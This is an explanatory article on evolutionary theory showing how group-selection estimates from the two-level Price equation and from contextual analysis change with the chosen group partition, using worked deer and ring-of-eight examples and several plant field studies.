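# How group-selection estimates depend on where group boundaries are drawn

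## What it means to estimate group selection

Group selection is natural selection among groups of organisms, such as herds or colonies, rather than among the organisms themselves. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams illustrated the difference by contrasting a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer. Fast deer escape predators more often than slow deer and leave more young, so over generations a herd comes to consist of fast deer, even if no herd does better than another. The herd is fast only in the sense that its members are. A fleet herd of deer would be one whose speed evolved because fast herds outdid slow herds.

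The two histories can be hard to tell apart in data. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), for example, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson imagine zebras that live in uniform herds, some entirely fast and some entirely slow. Fast zebras leave more offspring, and a zebra's success depends only on its own speed. Since no herd contains any variation, all differences in reproductive success are between herds. Yet it seems wrong to call this selection on herds, because each zebra would leave exactly as many offspring in a mixed herd.

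A difference between groups is not enough for selection on groups. Biologists and philosophers disagree about what else is needed, and part of their disagreement is over what should count as a group. To estimate group selection, a biologist records a trait, counts offspring, divides the population into groups, and works out how much of the change in the trait to credit to differences between those groups. The biologist observes the trait values and offspring counts in the animals but at least partly chooses how to divide them into groups, so the disagreement over what counts as a group matters for measurement.

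### Trait, fitness and covariance

A trait here is any property that a number can represent, such as running speed, antler size, or the presence (1) or absence (0) of a feature. Fitness is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population mean. Suppose a population has six deer, three fast (trait 1) and three slow (trait 0). Each fast deer leaves three fawns and each slow deer leaves one. The mean is two, so a fast deer has a relative fitness of 1.5 and a slow deer 0.5.

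Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is the average of each deer's trait multiplied by its relative fitness, minus the average trait multiplied by the average relative fitness. The products are 1.5 for each fast deer and 0 for each slow one, so their average across the six deer is 0.75. The average trait is 0.5, and the average relative fitness is always 1, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A positive covariance means that individuals with higher trait values tend to leave more offspring, and a negative one means that they tend to leave fewer. If all six deer had left two fawns each, the covariance would have been zero.

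If each fawn has only one parent, for simplicity, and runs as fast as that parent did, there are nine fast fawns and three slow ones. The average trait has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, and this increase of 0.25 equals the covariance.

### The Price equation for a single population

The match holds for any numbers. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the general result in a two-page letter to *Nature*. In the simplest form of the equation that Price (1970) derived there,

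Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

where z is the trait, w is relative fitness, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring. The proof is short, and Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets it out step by step. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so the average trait among the offspring is the average of w times z. Subtract the parents' average, which is the average of z. Because the average of w is 1, multiplying the parents' average by it alters nothing, and the result is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. That is the definition of covariance. The proof contains no genetics and no account of why fast deer do better.

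This short form assumes faithful copying, meaning that offspring have the same trait value as their parent. The full equation adds a transmission term for systematic differences between parents and offspring. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates it with three apples whose quality scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes only the best one, so average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, and the covariance of 0.4 accounts for the whole rise. If the shopper bruises every apple before choosing, lowering each score by 0.05, the basket averages 0.85. Selection still contributes 0.4, and the transmission term, which the short form omits, contributes −0.05.

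The assumption can hold on average even in sexual species, where a fawn resembles neither parent exactly. Price's own version followed the frequency of a gene instead of a visible trait. He pointed out that if the shuffling of genes in reproduction is random with respect to that gene, the extra term is zero apart from chance fluctuations, which tend to average out.

Chance also affects a covariance calculated from actual offspring numbers. For example, a slow deer may leave more fawns than a fast one because lightning struck the fast one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* therefore distinguishes fitness as an actual result from fitness as a propensity, or tendency to leave a certain number of offspring. Gardner removes luck by taking w as an expectation over all possible futures. A field biologist observes only one of those futures, so real estimates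 contain some luck. The six-deer example avoids this problem by assuming that the actual offspring numbers, three fawns and one fawn, are also the expected numbers.

Price also rewrote the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of fitness against the trait. Selection therefore requires both variation in the trait and an association between the trait and fitness. For the six deer, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is 1. The product equals the covariance even if the points lie far from the line.

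An equation like this follows from definitions, so it cannot predict what a population will do. In 2012, Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that the answer is crucial for a child who does not yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection. That is a fair defence of the equation, but it offers no help in choosing groups, because the equation holds for badly chosen groups as well as for good ones.

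### Partitions and altruism

A partition divides a population into groups so that every individual belongs to exactly one. Six deer can be partitioned in 203 ways, including a single herd of six and six groups of one. If the three fast deer form one herd and the three slow deer form another, the fast herd leaves nine fawns and the slow herd leaves three. If each fast deer is instead paired with a slow one, each of the three pairs leaves four fawns. The animals, their fawns and the total change of 0.25 are the same in both cases, but the groups differ in output only under the first partition. The two-level Price equation quantifies such differences by splitting the covariance into a between-group term and a within-group term.

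Choosing the sensible description is harder for altruism than for deer that run for themselves, and biologists' disputes about group selection have mostly been about altruism. An altruistic behaviour lowers the expected number of offspring of the individual that performs it and raises the number that others leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that intentions play no part in the definition, so insects can be altruists. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call, for example, attracts the predator's attention while its neighbours escape. Within a troop, silent monkeys benefit from the calls without taking the risk, so they should out-reproduce the callers. But a troop with many callers may survive better than a troop with few.

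In the same entry's numerical model, organisms interact in pairs and their offspring inherit their type perfectly. Two altruists leave 11 offspring each, and two selfish individuals leave 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish partner leaves 20 and the altruist none. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 offspring and selfish individuals 12.5, so the altruists' share falls from 50% to about 31%. The covariance between altruism and relative fitness is about −0.19. If individuals always pair with their own type, the averages are 11 and 5, the altruists' share rises to about 69%, and the covariance is about +0.19. At this starting frequency, the altruists' share rises when more than roughly 77% of altruists have altruistic partners.

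The different grouping changed Price's covariance here because the animals met different partners and so left different numbers of offspring. A biologist who redraws boundaries on paper, after the fawns or monkeys have been born, doesn't change any animal's fitness. The problem with group-selection estimates comes from this kind of redrawing.

What counts as altruism can depend on where the group boundaries lie. Wilson introduced a distinction between strong and weak altruism, which *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* (2008) explains in terms of who receives the benefit. Suppose one member of a group of four gives up one offspring to produce a benefit worth six. If the benefit goes to the other three, each gains two and the actor loses one. This is strong altruism, because the actor's loss is absolute. If all four share the benefit equally, the actor receives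 1.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead, while each companion gains 1.5. This is weak altruism, because the actor loses only relative to the rest of its group.

In their own argument, Sober and Wilson define altruists as less fit than selfish individuals in the same group, where groups with more altruists are fitter than groups with fewer. Both comparisons require specifying the groups. If a group contains only the actor, it has no other member whose fitness can be compared with the actor's.

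### How group selection fell from favour and came back

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals keep their numbers below what their food supply could support, so as not to exhaust it. He thought this restraint could evolve, despite its cost to the individual, because selection acted on whole populations and restraint benefited them. John Maynard Smith in 1964 and Williams in 1966 were the leading critics. A single unrestrained breeder in a restrained population will leave more offspring than its neighbours, and individuals reproduce much faster than populations die out, so unrestrained breeding should spread long before extinction removes the populations where it occurs. Mathematical models suggested that group selection could overcome this only if groups were small, migration slight and extinction frequent. Williams also denied that a benefit to the group was evidence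 of selection for that benefit. Earthworms improve the soil, for example, but their guts evolved to feed earthworms. Maynard Smith recalled for Web of Stories a long talk in Oxford with David Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain, at which they agreed that Wynne-Edwards was wrong and that W. D. Hamilton's theory of altruism among relatives was right. He said the name "kin selection" for Hamilton's idea came from that evening's discussion. Most biologists came to regard group selection as possible in principle but too weak to matter.

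These models took groups to be lasting populations, fixed in space and nearly closed to outsiders. In the 1970s Hamilton and Wilson independently worked with small, temporary groups instead. In *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), Wilson observed that a caterpillar spends its life on one or a few plants, while the adult butterfly ranges over whole fields. The animals that feed and compete together are therefore a much smaller set than the population that breeds together. Wilson called these smaller sets trait groups, and they can differ in output every generation without any of them going extinct. This bewildered Maynard Smith, who explained in a 1987 passage, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), that for him "group selection" had come to imply groups isolated enough to act as units of evolution, and that he had been calling Wilson's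 process kin selection for ten years. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015), Gardner wrote that theorists widely accept that group traits and group fitness can covary in nature. He blamed part of the old controversy on people confusing selection among groups with the much stronger claim that groups have adaptations of their own.

Much of the reconciliation, then, came from counting more things as groups. Wynne-Edwards's populations, if they existed, would have had boundaries that a naturalist could look for on a map. A group of caterpillars on one plant may also have such a boundary, but plants and territorial animals often interact only with their nearest neighbours, so two competent biologists could divide the same field of them into different groups. They would agree on each individual's trait value and offspring count, and on the total change in the average trait value.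 The question is which of their statements about selection would depend on how they drew the groups.

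## How the Price equation's group term changes with the partition

Two biologists who divide the same field of plants into different groups can each apply the two-level Price equation to their own groups. The equation's between-group term depends only on the groups' averages, and its within-group term depends on differences among members of the same group. Price published the two-level equation in 1972, and Hamilton developed it in 1975. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection to those two papers.

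### Splitting the covariance

The derivation needs only the definition of covariance. Let W be the number of offspring, as opposed to relative fitness w. Cov(W, z) is mean fitness times Cov(w, z), so with faithful copying, dividing Cov(W, z) by mean fitness gives the change in the average trait. For the whole population,

Cov(W, z) = E(Wz) − W̄z̄

where E means an average and the bars mark population averages. Now partition the population, and let Wᵢ and zᵢ be the average fitness and average trait in group i. Inside that group the same definition holds, and rearranging it gives

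Eᵢ(Wz) = Covᵢ(W, z) + Wᵢzᵢ

Next, average both sides over all the groups, giving each group a weight proportional to its size. Because every individual belongs to exactly one group, the average of the group averages on the left is the population average:

E(Wz) = E[Covᵢ(W, z)] + E(Wᵢzᵢ)

Finally, subtract W̄z̄ from both sides. The left side becomes Cov(W, z). On the right, E(Wᵢzᵢ) − W̄z̄ is the average product of the group means minus the product of their averages, which is the covariance of the group means. So

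Cov(W, z) = Cov(Wᵢ, zᵢ) + E[Covᵢ(W, z)]

The first term on the right is the between-group term and the second is the within-group term.

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat sets out another way to derive this result in an appendix to *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection*. The derivation first treats whole groups as the parents in the ordinary Price equation. A group whose selfish members out-reproduce its altruists leaves offspring that are, on average, less altruistic than it was. At the group level, this is unfaithful copying, so it goes into the transmission term. But the group is also a population, so the Price equation applies to it too. If individuals copy their own traits faithfully, all the change inside the group comes from selection among its members. Substituting that change into the transmission term produces the within-group term. Frank points out that the same substitution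 can be repeated for subgroups within groups, and so on down.

In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner formally defines group selection as the covariance of group means. He calls the other term "within-group selection" rather than "individual selection", because the latter could equally describe the undivided covariance.

The derivation assumes only that the groups form a partition. If an individual belonged to two groups, the average over groups would count it twice and the two sides of the equation would no longer match. Frank notes that the group labels need not have any spatial or biological meaning, and that a group's descendants need not stay together.

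### Eight individuals in a ring

A small population shows how much the terms can vary. Eight individuals stand in a ring, four of them altruists (A, z = 1) and four selfish (S, z = 0). They interact in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and 7 with 8. Each individual has a baseline of two offspring. An altruist gives up one of its own and gives its partner three more.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
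|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | A | A | A | S | A | S | S | S |
| Trait z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitness W | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

There are 24 offspring, an average of three per parent, and the altruists produced ten of them. The average of W times z is 10/8, or 1.25, and the product of the averages is 3 × 0.5, or 1.5, so the total covariance is −0.25. Dividing by the mean fitness of three gives a change of −0.083 in the altruists' share, which falls from 50% to 41.7%.

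The next table splits the same −0.25 under five partitions. Each individual has the same partner and the same number of offspring in every row.

| Partition | Groups | Between-group term | Within-group term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting pairs | (1,2) (3,4) (5,6) (7,8) | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Pairs shifted by one place | (2,3) (4,5) (6,7) (8,1) | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Fours | (1–4) (5–8) | +0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
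| One group | (1–8) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sorted by type | (1,2,3,5) (4,6,7,8) | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

When the groups are the interacting pairs, the between-group term is positive. Members of the altruist pair average four offspring, members of the mixed pairs three, and members of the selfish pair two. Within each mixed pair, the selfish member has five offspring and the altruist one, which gives a covariance of −1 between altruism and offspring number. The two uniform pairs contribute zero because the trait doesn't vary within them, so the average over the four pairs is −0.5. Selection between pairs therefore adds 8.3 percentage points to the altruists' share of the population, and selection within pairs removes 16.7. A biologist would conclude, as in the usual account of altruism, that group selection favoured altruism but was weaker than the selection against it within pairs.

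Shifting every boundary by one place reverses the first half of that conclusion. The between-group term becomes negative, so selection between groups appears to work against altruism. This happens because the shifted boundaries separate every individual from its partner, and all the help crosses from one group to another. Both partitions contain one pair of altruists, two mixed pairs and one selfish pair, so the make-up of the groups cannot explain the change. In this ring, each shifted pair happens to receive help from one outside altruist, worth three offspring. The pairs therefore differ only in how many offspring their own members give up by helping. Individuals 2 and 3 both help and average 2.5 offspring, the mixed pairs average 3, and individuals 6 and 7 do not help and average 3.5. An extra altruist lowers a shifted pair's total by one offspring, whereas it raises an interacting pair's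 total by two.

The within-group term changes for the same reason. Individual 5 has one offspring and its selfish neighbour 4 has five, so this pair contributes −1 as before. In the other mixed pair, the altruist, individual 1, has four offspring and its selfish neighbour 8 has two. Individual 1 did well because individual 2, which is now in another group, helped it. This pair contributes +0.5, so the average over the four pairs is only −0.125.

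Each group of four consists of two whole interacting pairs, so no help crosses a group boundary. Average fitness is two plus twice the proportion of altruists, as it is for the interacting pairs, but the between-group term is half as large. That term is a covariance, which equals the slope times the variance. The slope is the same, but the variance is smaller because the proportions of altruists in the fours are 0.75 and 0.25, while those in the pairs range from 0 to 1. The other +0.125 is now part of the within-group term. Splitting that term again, as Frank describes, gives +0.125 for selection between the pairs inside each four and −0.5 for selection within pairs. A biologist working with fours would therefore count as within-group selection some of what a colleague working with pairs would call group selection.

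The last two rows are extreme cases. With only one group, the between-group term is zero, and all selection counts as within-group. Sorting by type leaves no trait variation within either group, so all selection counts as between-group. The altruists average 2.5 offspring and the selfish individuals 3.5, so the entire loss of altruism counts as group selection against it. Eight groups of one would give the same values for both terms. All selection also counts as between-group in Sober and Wilson's uniform zebra herds.

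### Groups drawn by lot

It might seem that a partition with no biological basis would at least give a between-group term near zero. In general it doesn't. Suppose someone divides a population of N individuals into groups of n by drawing lots. The expected between-group term is then

Cov(W, z) × (N − n) / (n(N − 1))

To see why, take one of these groups. Its average fitness differs from the population average by the sum of its members' deviations divided by n, and the same is true of its average trait. Multiplying the two sums gives n² products. In n of them, the fitness and the trait belong to the same individual, and the expected product is Cov(W, z). In the other n(n − 1), they belong to two different individuals. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the trait deviations of everyone else in the population add up to minus the first individual's own, and the expected product is −Cov(W,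 z)/(N − 1). Adding up all the expected products and dividing by n² gives the formula. Zuev (2013), in *Math 408, Lecture 15*, uses the same step to find the variance of a sample average when sampling without replacement.

For random pairs in the ring, the expected group term is −0.25 × 6/14, or about −0.107. It is negative because altruists have fewer offspring on average than selfish individuals, so a random pair with two altruists tends to do worse than one with none, whether or not its members interact. Larger groups average out more of this difference, and the expected term for random fours is only −0.036. Increasing the population size N does not remove the effect, because the group term's expected share of the total covariance approaches 1/n, which is half for random pairs.

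The between-group term can be nonzero even when individuals do not interact. In the earlier example, none of the six deer affects another's fitness, and the covariance of speed and relative fitness is 0.25. If a biologist pairs the deer at random, the expected between-group term is 0.1. By Gardner's definition, 40% of the selection for speed would then be group selection on average, even though the biologist made up the pairs.

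A single random pairing can give a between-group term far from the average. Of the 105 ways to pair the eight individuals in the ring, 63 give a negative between-group term, 24 give zero and 18 give a positive one. The lowest value, −0.5, occurs when 3 is paired with 5, 4 with 6, and 1 and 2 each with one of the selfish individuals 7 and 8. The within-group term is then +0.25, so altruism appears to be favored within groups and disfavored between them, the opposite of the usual account.

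Two pairings produce the highest value, +0.25. One is the true set of interacting pairs. The other puts 3 with 6 and 4 with 5, although neither pair interacts. Both pairings also have the same within-group term, because individuals 4 and 6 have identical offspring counts. So even a biologist who knew the correct values of both terms could not infer the correct groups from them.

### Choosing the partition

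The two-level Price equation holds exactly for every partition, so it gives no basis for choosing among them. Statisticians can choose the model with the smallest error, but the equation leaves no error under any partition.

Bourrat observes that the Price equation is an identity, so it applies even to entities whose only meaning is imposed by an observer, such as half-organisms. Researchers must specify the entities before using the equation, and must add further assumptions before drawing any conclusion about causes. Standard tests of group selection take the groups as given and cannot establish whether they are the right ones. Bourrat calls this general difficulty the "arbitrary unit problem." Knowing that individuals interact does not remove it, because individuals in the shifted pairs also interact, just not with each other.

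In the ring, individuals 2 and 3 together left five offspring and 6 and 7 left seven, wherever the group boundaries are drawn. One could therefore argue that the differences between groups are real. Bourrat responds that if a group is arbitrary, so are its properties. That seems too strong for the counts themselves, which are facts about four individuals. But it is right about using them as evidence of group selection, because that requires treating the combined output of 2 and 3 as the success of a single unit, and only the partition makes them a unit.

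A more practical objection is that competent biologists know what groups they are studying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* raises this objection against Bourrat in defence of contextual analysis, the regression method that many biologists use instead of the Price equation. It argues that statistical tools do not divide up populations and that scientists have to apply them intelligently, because "the tools do not do the science". The same defence would cover the Price equation. Nobody who had watched the ring would have chosen the shifted pairs, since individuals 2 and 3 never interacted, and the formula is hardly at fault if someone ignores what the animals do and gets a misleading answer.

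Bourrat accepts that biologists sometimes know where to draw group boundaries, but the boundaries are not always easy to discern. Even when a biologist's intuition is reliable, it is worth finding out what criterion lies behind it. A criterion is needed most where researchers disagree about whether there are groups at all, as with biofilms (mats of bacteria that share a protective material) and lineages of single cells that are starting to form multicellular bodies. In such cases, appealing to what competent biologists know assumes an answer to the question they are investigating.

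The ring partly supports both sides. A biologist can rule out the shifted pairs by observing who helps whom, without a better equation. But those observations can't decide between the interacting pairs and the fours, because no help crosses a boundary in either, even though one has twice the between-group term of the other. The biologist would need another reason to prefer the smaller groups.

Even groups with clear boundaries can raise a similar difficulty. The members of a honeybee colony differ in age, sex and caste, and these differences affect reproduction for reasons unrelated to the genes under study. Gardner therefore calculates a separate covariance for each class of individual. The unit in his between-group term is then the set of members of one class within a colony, such as all the queens or all the males, rather than the whole colony. A biologist still has to decide how to divide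 up the colony's members before estimating anything.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, doubts that there is a single correct grouping. In his view, the theory works for essentially any grouping, though most possible groupings have no biological meaning. Biologists naturally prefer groups whose members interact directly, stay together or share interests, but the value of each preference depends on the organism, the purpose of the study and partly the researcher's taste. This reasonably describes how biologists choose groups, but a between-group term of +0.25 has a definite meaning only alongside the list of groups used and the reason for choosing them.

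In a passage Frank quotes from the 1972 paper, Price recommended his mathematics mainly for deriving general relations and clarifying ideas "rather than for numerical calculation". Biologists who measure multilevel selection in the field or the laboratory now mostly use contextual analysis, which can at least separate the effect of an individual's own trait from that of its group's average.

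## How contextual analysis depends on the groups it is given

Contextual analysis is a regression, meaning a formula with coefficients that make its predictions fit the data as closely as possible. It predicts an individual's number of offspring from its own trait and the average trait of its group:

W = a + b₁z + b₂Z + e

As before, W is the individual's number of offspring and z is its trait. Z is the average trait of its group, including the individual. The constant is a, and the remaining error is e. The coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in offspring between two individuals whose traits differ by one unit but whose groups have the same average. The coefficient b₂ is the expected difference in offspring between two individuals with the same trait whose groups' averages differ by one unit. Biologists who use the method generally treat a nonzero b₂ as evidence of group selection.

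Contextual analysis began in the social sciences, and Heisler and Damuth extended it to the study of natural selection in 1987. It addresses a fault of the Price split, which counts a difference between groups as group selection even when the difference comes entirely from the effects of individuals' own traits.

The regression can also split the total covariance. A least-squares regression leaves an error that is uncorrelated with z, so substituting the formula for W gives

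Cov(W, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Cov(Z, z)

If the groups form a partition, Cov(Z, z) equals Var(Z), because the traits of each group's members average out to Z. Therefore

Cov(W, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Var(Z)

The first term is the individual part and the second is the group part. The same substitution turns the Price equation's between-group term into (b₁ + b₂)Var(Z). This is the group part plus b₁Var(Z), the contribution of individuals' own traits to the differences between groups.

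For the six deer, random pairing gave an expected between-group term of 0.1. Contextual analysis corrects this in nine of the 15 possible pairings, where b₂ = 0. In the other six, every pair has one fast and one slow deer, so Z is the same for all the deer and b₂ cannot be estimated.

### The ring of eight

In the ring of eight individuals from the previous section, each altruist gives up one offspring and gives its partner three more. The next table shows the results of contextual analysis for the same five partitions. The last column shows how much of the variance in offspring number the regression accounts for.

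| Partition | b₁ | b₂ | Individual part | Group part | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting pairs | −4 | 6 | −1.0 | +0.75 | 100% |
| Pairs shifted by one place | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 10% |
| Fours | −2 | 4 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 40% |
| One group | no estimate | no estimate | – | – | – |
| Sorted by type | no estimate | no estimate | – | – | – |

The coefficients are easy to check by hand. b₁ is the slope of fitness against the trait within groups, and b₁ + b₂ is the slope across group averages. In each mixed pair, the altruist has one offspring and the selfish individual has five, so b₁ is −4. Average fitness rises from two in pairs with no altruists to four in pairs with two altruists, so the slope across pairs is 2 and b₂ is 2 − (−4), or 6.

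b₁ is −4, even though helping costs an altruist only one offspring, because b₁ compares individuals whose groups have the same average. If an individual becomes an altruist and its pair's average stays the same, its partner must have stopped being one. The individual then loses one offspring by helping and three by no longer receiving help.

With the shifted pairs, both slopes are −1, so b₂ is zero. This is more sensible than the Price equation's between-group term of −0.125, because the members of a shifted pair have no effect on each other. b₁ also correctly measures how much helping reduces the altruist's own fitness. However, a biologist who had only this analysis would conclude that altruism in the ring harms the altruist and benefits no one else. In fact, every altruist gives its partner three offspring, but the regression does not detect this because the partner is always in a different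 group.

The group part of contextual analysis is three times as large for the interacting pairs as for the groups of four, while the Price equation's between-group term was only twice as large. In this comparison, contextual analysis is more sensitive to the choice of groups than the Price equation, which it was meant to improve on.

With a single group, Z is 0.5 for all eight individuals, so it cannot account for differences in their fitness. If the individuals are instead grouped by type, each one's Z equals its own z. Altruists average one offspring fewer than selfish individuals, so b₁ + b₂ must be −1, but any two coefficients with that sum fit the data equally well, such as −1 and 0 or 9 and −10.

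Sober and Wilson's uniform zebra herds have the same problem. The correct value of b₂ for them is zero, but contextual analysis cannot estimate it without at least one mixed herd. Groups in real populations are rarely uniform, but when their members closely resemble one another, z and Z are nearly the same variable, so the estimates of b₁ and b₂ are very imprecise.

Contextual analysis only partly solves the problem of arbitrary groups. The eight individuals can be paired in 105 ways, and 72 of these pairings allow an estimate of b₂. The average b₂ across the 72 is zero, while the average between-group term in the Price equation was about −0.107, so contextual analysis removes that bias. But only 36 of the 72 pairings give a b₂ of exactly zero. Another 18 give a positive b₂ and 18 a negative one, with values from −6 to 6. A biologist who pairs the individuals at random can therefore still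 get a large group part of either sign.

### Leaving the individual out of its group

The neighbour approach is a variant that replaces Z with N, the average trait of the group's other members. In a pair, N is simply the partner's trait:

W = a + c₁z + c₂N + e

For the interacting pairs, c₁ is −1 and c₂ is 3, the actual cost of helping and benefit to the partner, so these coefficients are easier to interpret than −4 and 6. When all groups have n members, b₂ = c₂n/(n − 1) and b₁ = c₁ − c₂/(n − 1). These equations follow from formulas in Lehtonen's *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*.

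The individual part is now c₁Var(z), or −0.25, and the group part is c₂Cov(N, z). In the ring, two of the four altruists and two of the four selfish individuals have an altruistic partner. Altruists are therefore no more likely than selfish individuals to receive help, as in a large population that pairs at random, so the covariance and the group part are both zero. Contextual analysis gave a group part of +0.75 for the same pairs and offspring.

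The difference arises because Z includes the individual's own trait. Even if partners are random, altruists are in more altruistic groups on average, because each altruist counts towards its own group's average. In the ring, Z averages 0.75 for altruists and 0.25 for selfish individuals. Contextual analysis, unlike the neighbour approach, counts this as an association between individuals and their groups.

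Lehtonen shows that a common form of kin selection theory is based on the same neighbour regression. In that theory, −c₁ is the cost of a trait, c₂ is its benefit, and Cov(N, z)/Var(z) is relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads if the benefit times relatedness exceeds the cost. In the ring, the benefit is 3, relatedness is 0 and the cost is 1, so altruism declines.

The neighbour approach also gives a group part of zero for the shifted pairs and for the fours. The results agree because z and N are uncorrelated for these groups in this particular ring. If altruists had altruistic companions more often than selfish individuals did, the group part would depend on which companions the biologist counted. Even in the ring, c₂ is 3 for the interacting pairs and 0 for the shifted pairs, so a biologist needs the right groups to measure the benefit of help.

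### Different answers for the same groups

Biologists who agree on the groups may still disagree about how much group selection there is. Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how a trait affects fitness. Without the constant and error terms, fitness is b₁z + b₂Z. Contextual analysis assigns b₁z to the individual and b₂Z to the group, while the Price equation assigns them b₁(z − Z) and (b₁ + b₂)Z, which add up to the same fitness.

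Contextual analysis treats the individual effect of a trait as absolute, so the trait adds or subtracts the same number of offspring whoever else is in the group. The Price equation treats this effect as relative, so it depends only on how an individual compares with its group mates. If a trait affects only its bearer, like a deer's speed, the absolute reading is right and the Price equation indicates group selection where there is none.

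Contextual analysis has a problem with soft selection, in which every group leaves the same number of offspring and its members compete for shares. Suppose each pair in the ring could raise only six offspring, and a selfish individual took five of them whenever its partner was an altruist. Members of uniform pairs would have three each. The Price equation's between-group term would be zero because all pairs would have the same output. Contextual analysis would still give a group part of +0.5, along with an individual part of −1.0, from b₁ = −4 and b₂ = 4.

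Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, accepts this result. In his view, individual and group selection are both acting, and group selection cancels the differences in output that individual selection would otherwise produce. Thies and Watson reply that the group's average affects an individual's share only through competition inside the group, so this influence should count as part of the individual effect. Their reading seems more natural if group selection means that some groups do better than others, since here none does. Goodnight's is consistent if group selection means only that fitness depends on the group's average.

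Thies and Watson discuss a case from the philosopher Samir Okasha in which the group boundaries are hardly in doubt. The individuals are copies of a gene, and the groups are organisms that carry two copies each. An organism with two copies of version A leaves four gametes (eggs or sperm), one with two copies of B leaves two, and one with a copy of each leaves three. In the mixed organism, A gets into two of the three gametes, more than its fair share. Each copy of A therefore leaves two descendants and each copy of B leaves one, whatever the other copy is. Contextual analysis gives b₂ = 0 and so no selection between organisms, even though some organisms leave twice as many gametes as others. The Price equation gives nonzero terms at both levels.

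Thies and Watson conclude that no statistical argument can show which method is right in general, and they propose an experiment instead. Their example is the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of streams. Aggressive males mate more, but they also harass females, which leave patches where the males are aggressive, so all the males in those patches reproduce less. A researcher could remove this shared effect by stopping the females from leaving. If a male's success then depended only on his own aggressiveness, contextual analysis would describe the system better. If it still depended on how aggressive his patch mates were, the males would be competing for shares, as the Price equation assumes.

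They acknowledge that such an experiment may not be feasible, and that neither method may fit a particular species. They also take the groups as given. The experimenter has to decide what counts as a patch before putting a barrier around it, and the experiment would not show whether the barrier was in the right place.

### Boundaries in the field

Jewelweed is a North American annual plant that can grow in continuous stands with no visible groups. In *Multilevel Selection in Natural Populations of Impatiens capensis*, Stevens, Goodnight and Kalisz (1995) applied contextual analysis to plants growing this way. They described their study as the first to partition selection on visible traits in a natural population. According to Goodnight, they compared neighbourhoods of increasing size around individual plants and found that neighbours more than 0.25 metres away had little influence on a plant's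 fitness. They therefore counted only the neighbours within that distance.

With the boundary fixed at 0.25 metres, the result still depended on the measure of fitness. Larger plants survived better and produced more open flowers, and the neighbours' traits had no significant effect on either measure. For the closed flowers, which pollinate themselves, individual selection favoured large plants and group selection favoured small ones, with roughly equal strength. Goodnight interprets this as soft selection, so Thies and Watson would presumably not call it group selection.

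A correlation between neighbours' size and a plant's fitness does not show that the neighbours caused the difference in fitness. Kelly (1996), in *Kin Selection in the Annual Plant Impatiens capensis*, tested for a causal effect by clipping the growing tips of all the jewelweed within 30 centimetres of selected central plants. In 1993 he worked in three patches, with 20 central plants in each, and clipped the neighbours of half the central plants. In one patch, clipping made the neighbours leafier and the central plants produced significantly more fruit. In the other two, it had little effect on either. The following year, in a new patch with 80 central plants, those with clipped neighbours scored more than twice as high on a measure combining survival and fruit production.

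Kelly also showed that a regression can miss a real effect of neighbours. When he added each central plant's own leaf number to the analysis of the patch that responded in 1993, the effect of clipping disappeared. Bushier neighbours had let the central plants grow more leaves, which led to more fruit. Because the regression compared plants with equal numbers of leaves, this benefit was counted as an effect of the plant's own leaf number. A b₂ of zero is therefore weak evidence that a plant's neighbours do not matter.

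In *Multilevel Phenotypic Selection on Morphological Characters in a Metapopulation of Silene tatarica*, Aspi, Jäkäläniemi and colleagues (2003) treated each spatially distinct stand of a riverbank plant as a patch. Over two years they related each plant's reproductive success to its height and number of stems, the patch averages of both traits, and plant density. Their rule suits a plant that grows in clumps, but a biologist still has to decide how wide a gap makes two stands distinct. A wider minimum gap would merge some patches and change their averages.

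In *Density-Dependent Multilevel Selection in the Great Lakes Sea Rocket*, Donohue (2004) planted the groups herself, which avoided the question of where to draw their boundaries. She grew sea rocket, a beach plant, at three densities and analysed 1,157 plants. At low density, four plants each had a separate square of sand. At intermediate density, eight seedlings stood in two rows, and at high density, 20 were packed together. She expressed traits in standard deviations and fitness relative to the average at each density.

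At intermediate density, the coefficients for a plant's own height and stem mass were −1.52 and 3.59, and the coefficients for its group's average height and stem mass were 2.11 and −1.81. All four were statistically significant. Short, heavy plants did best, especially in groups that were tall and light on average. At high density, the group coefficients were 0.30 and −0.31, and neither was significant.

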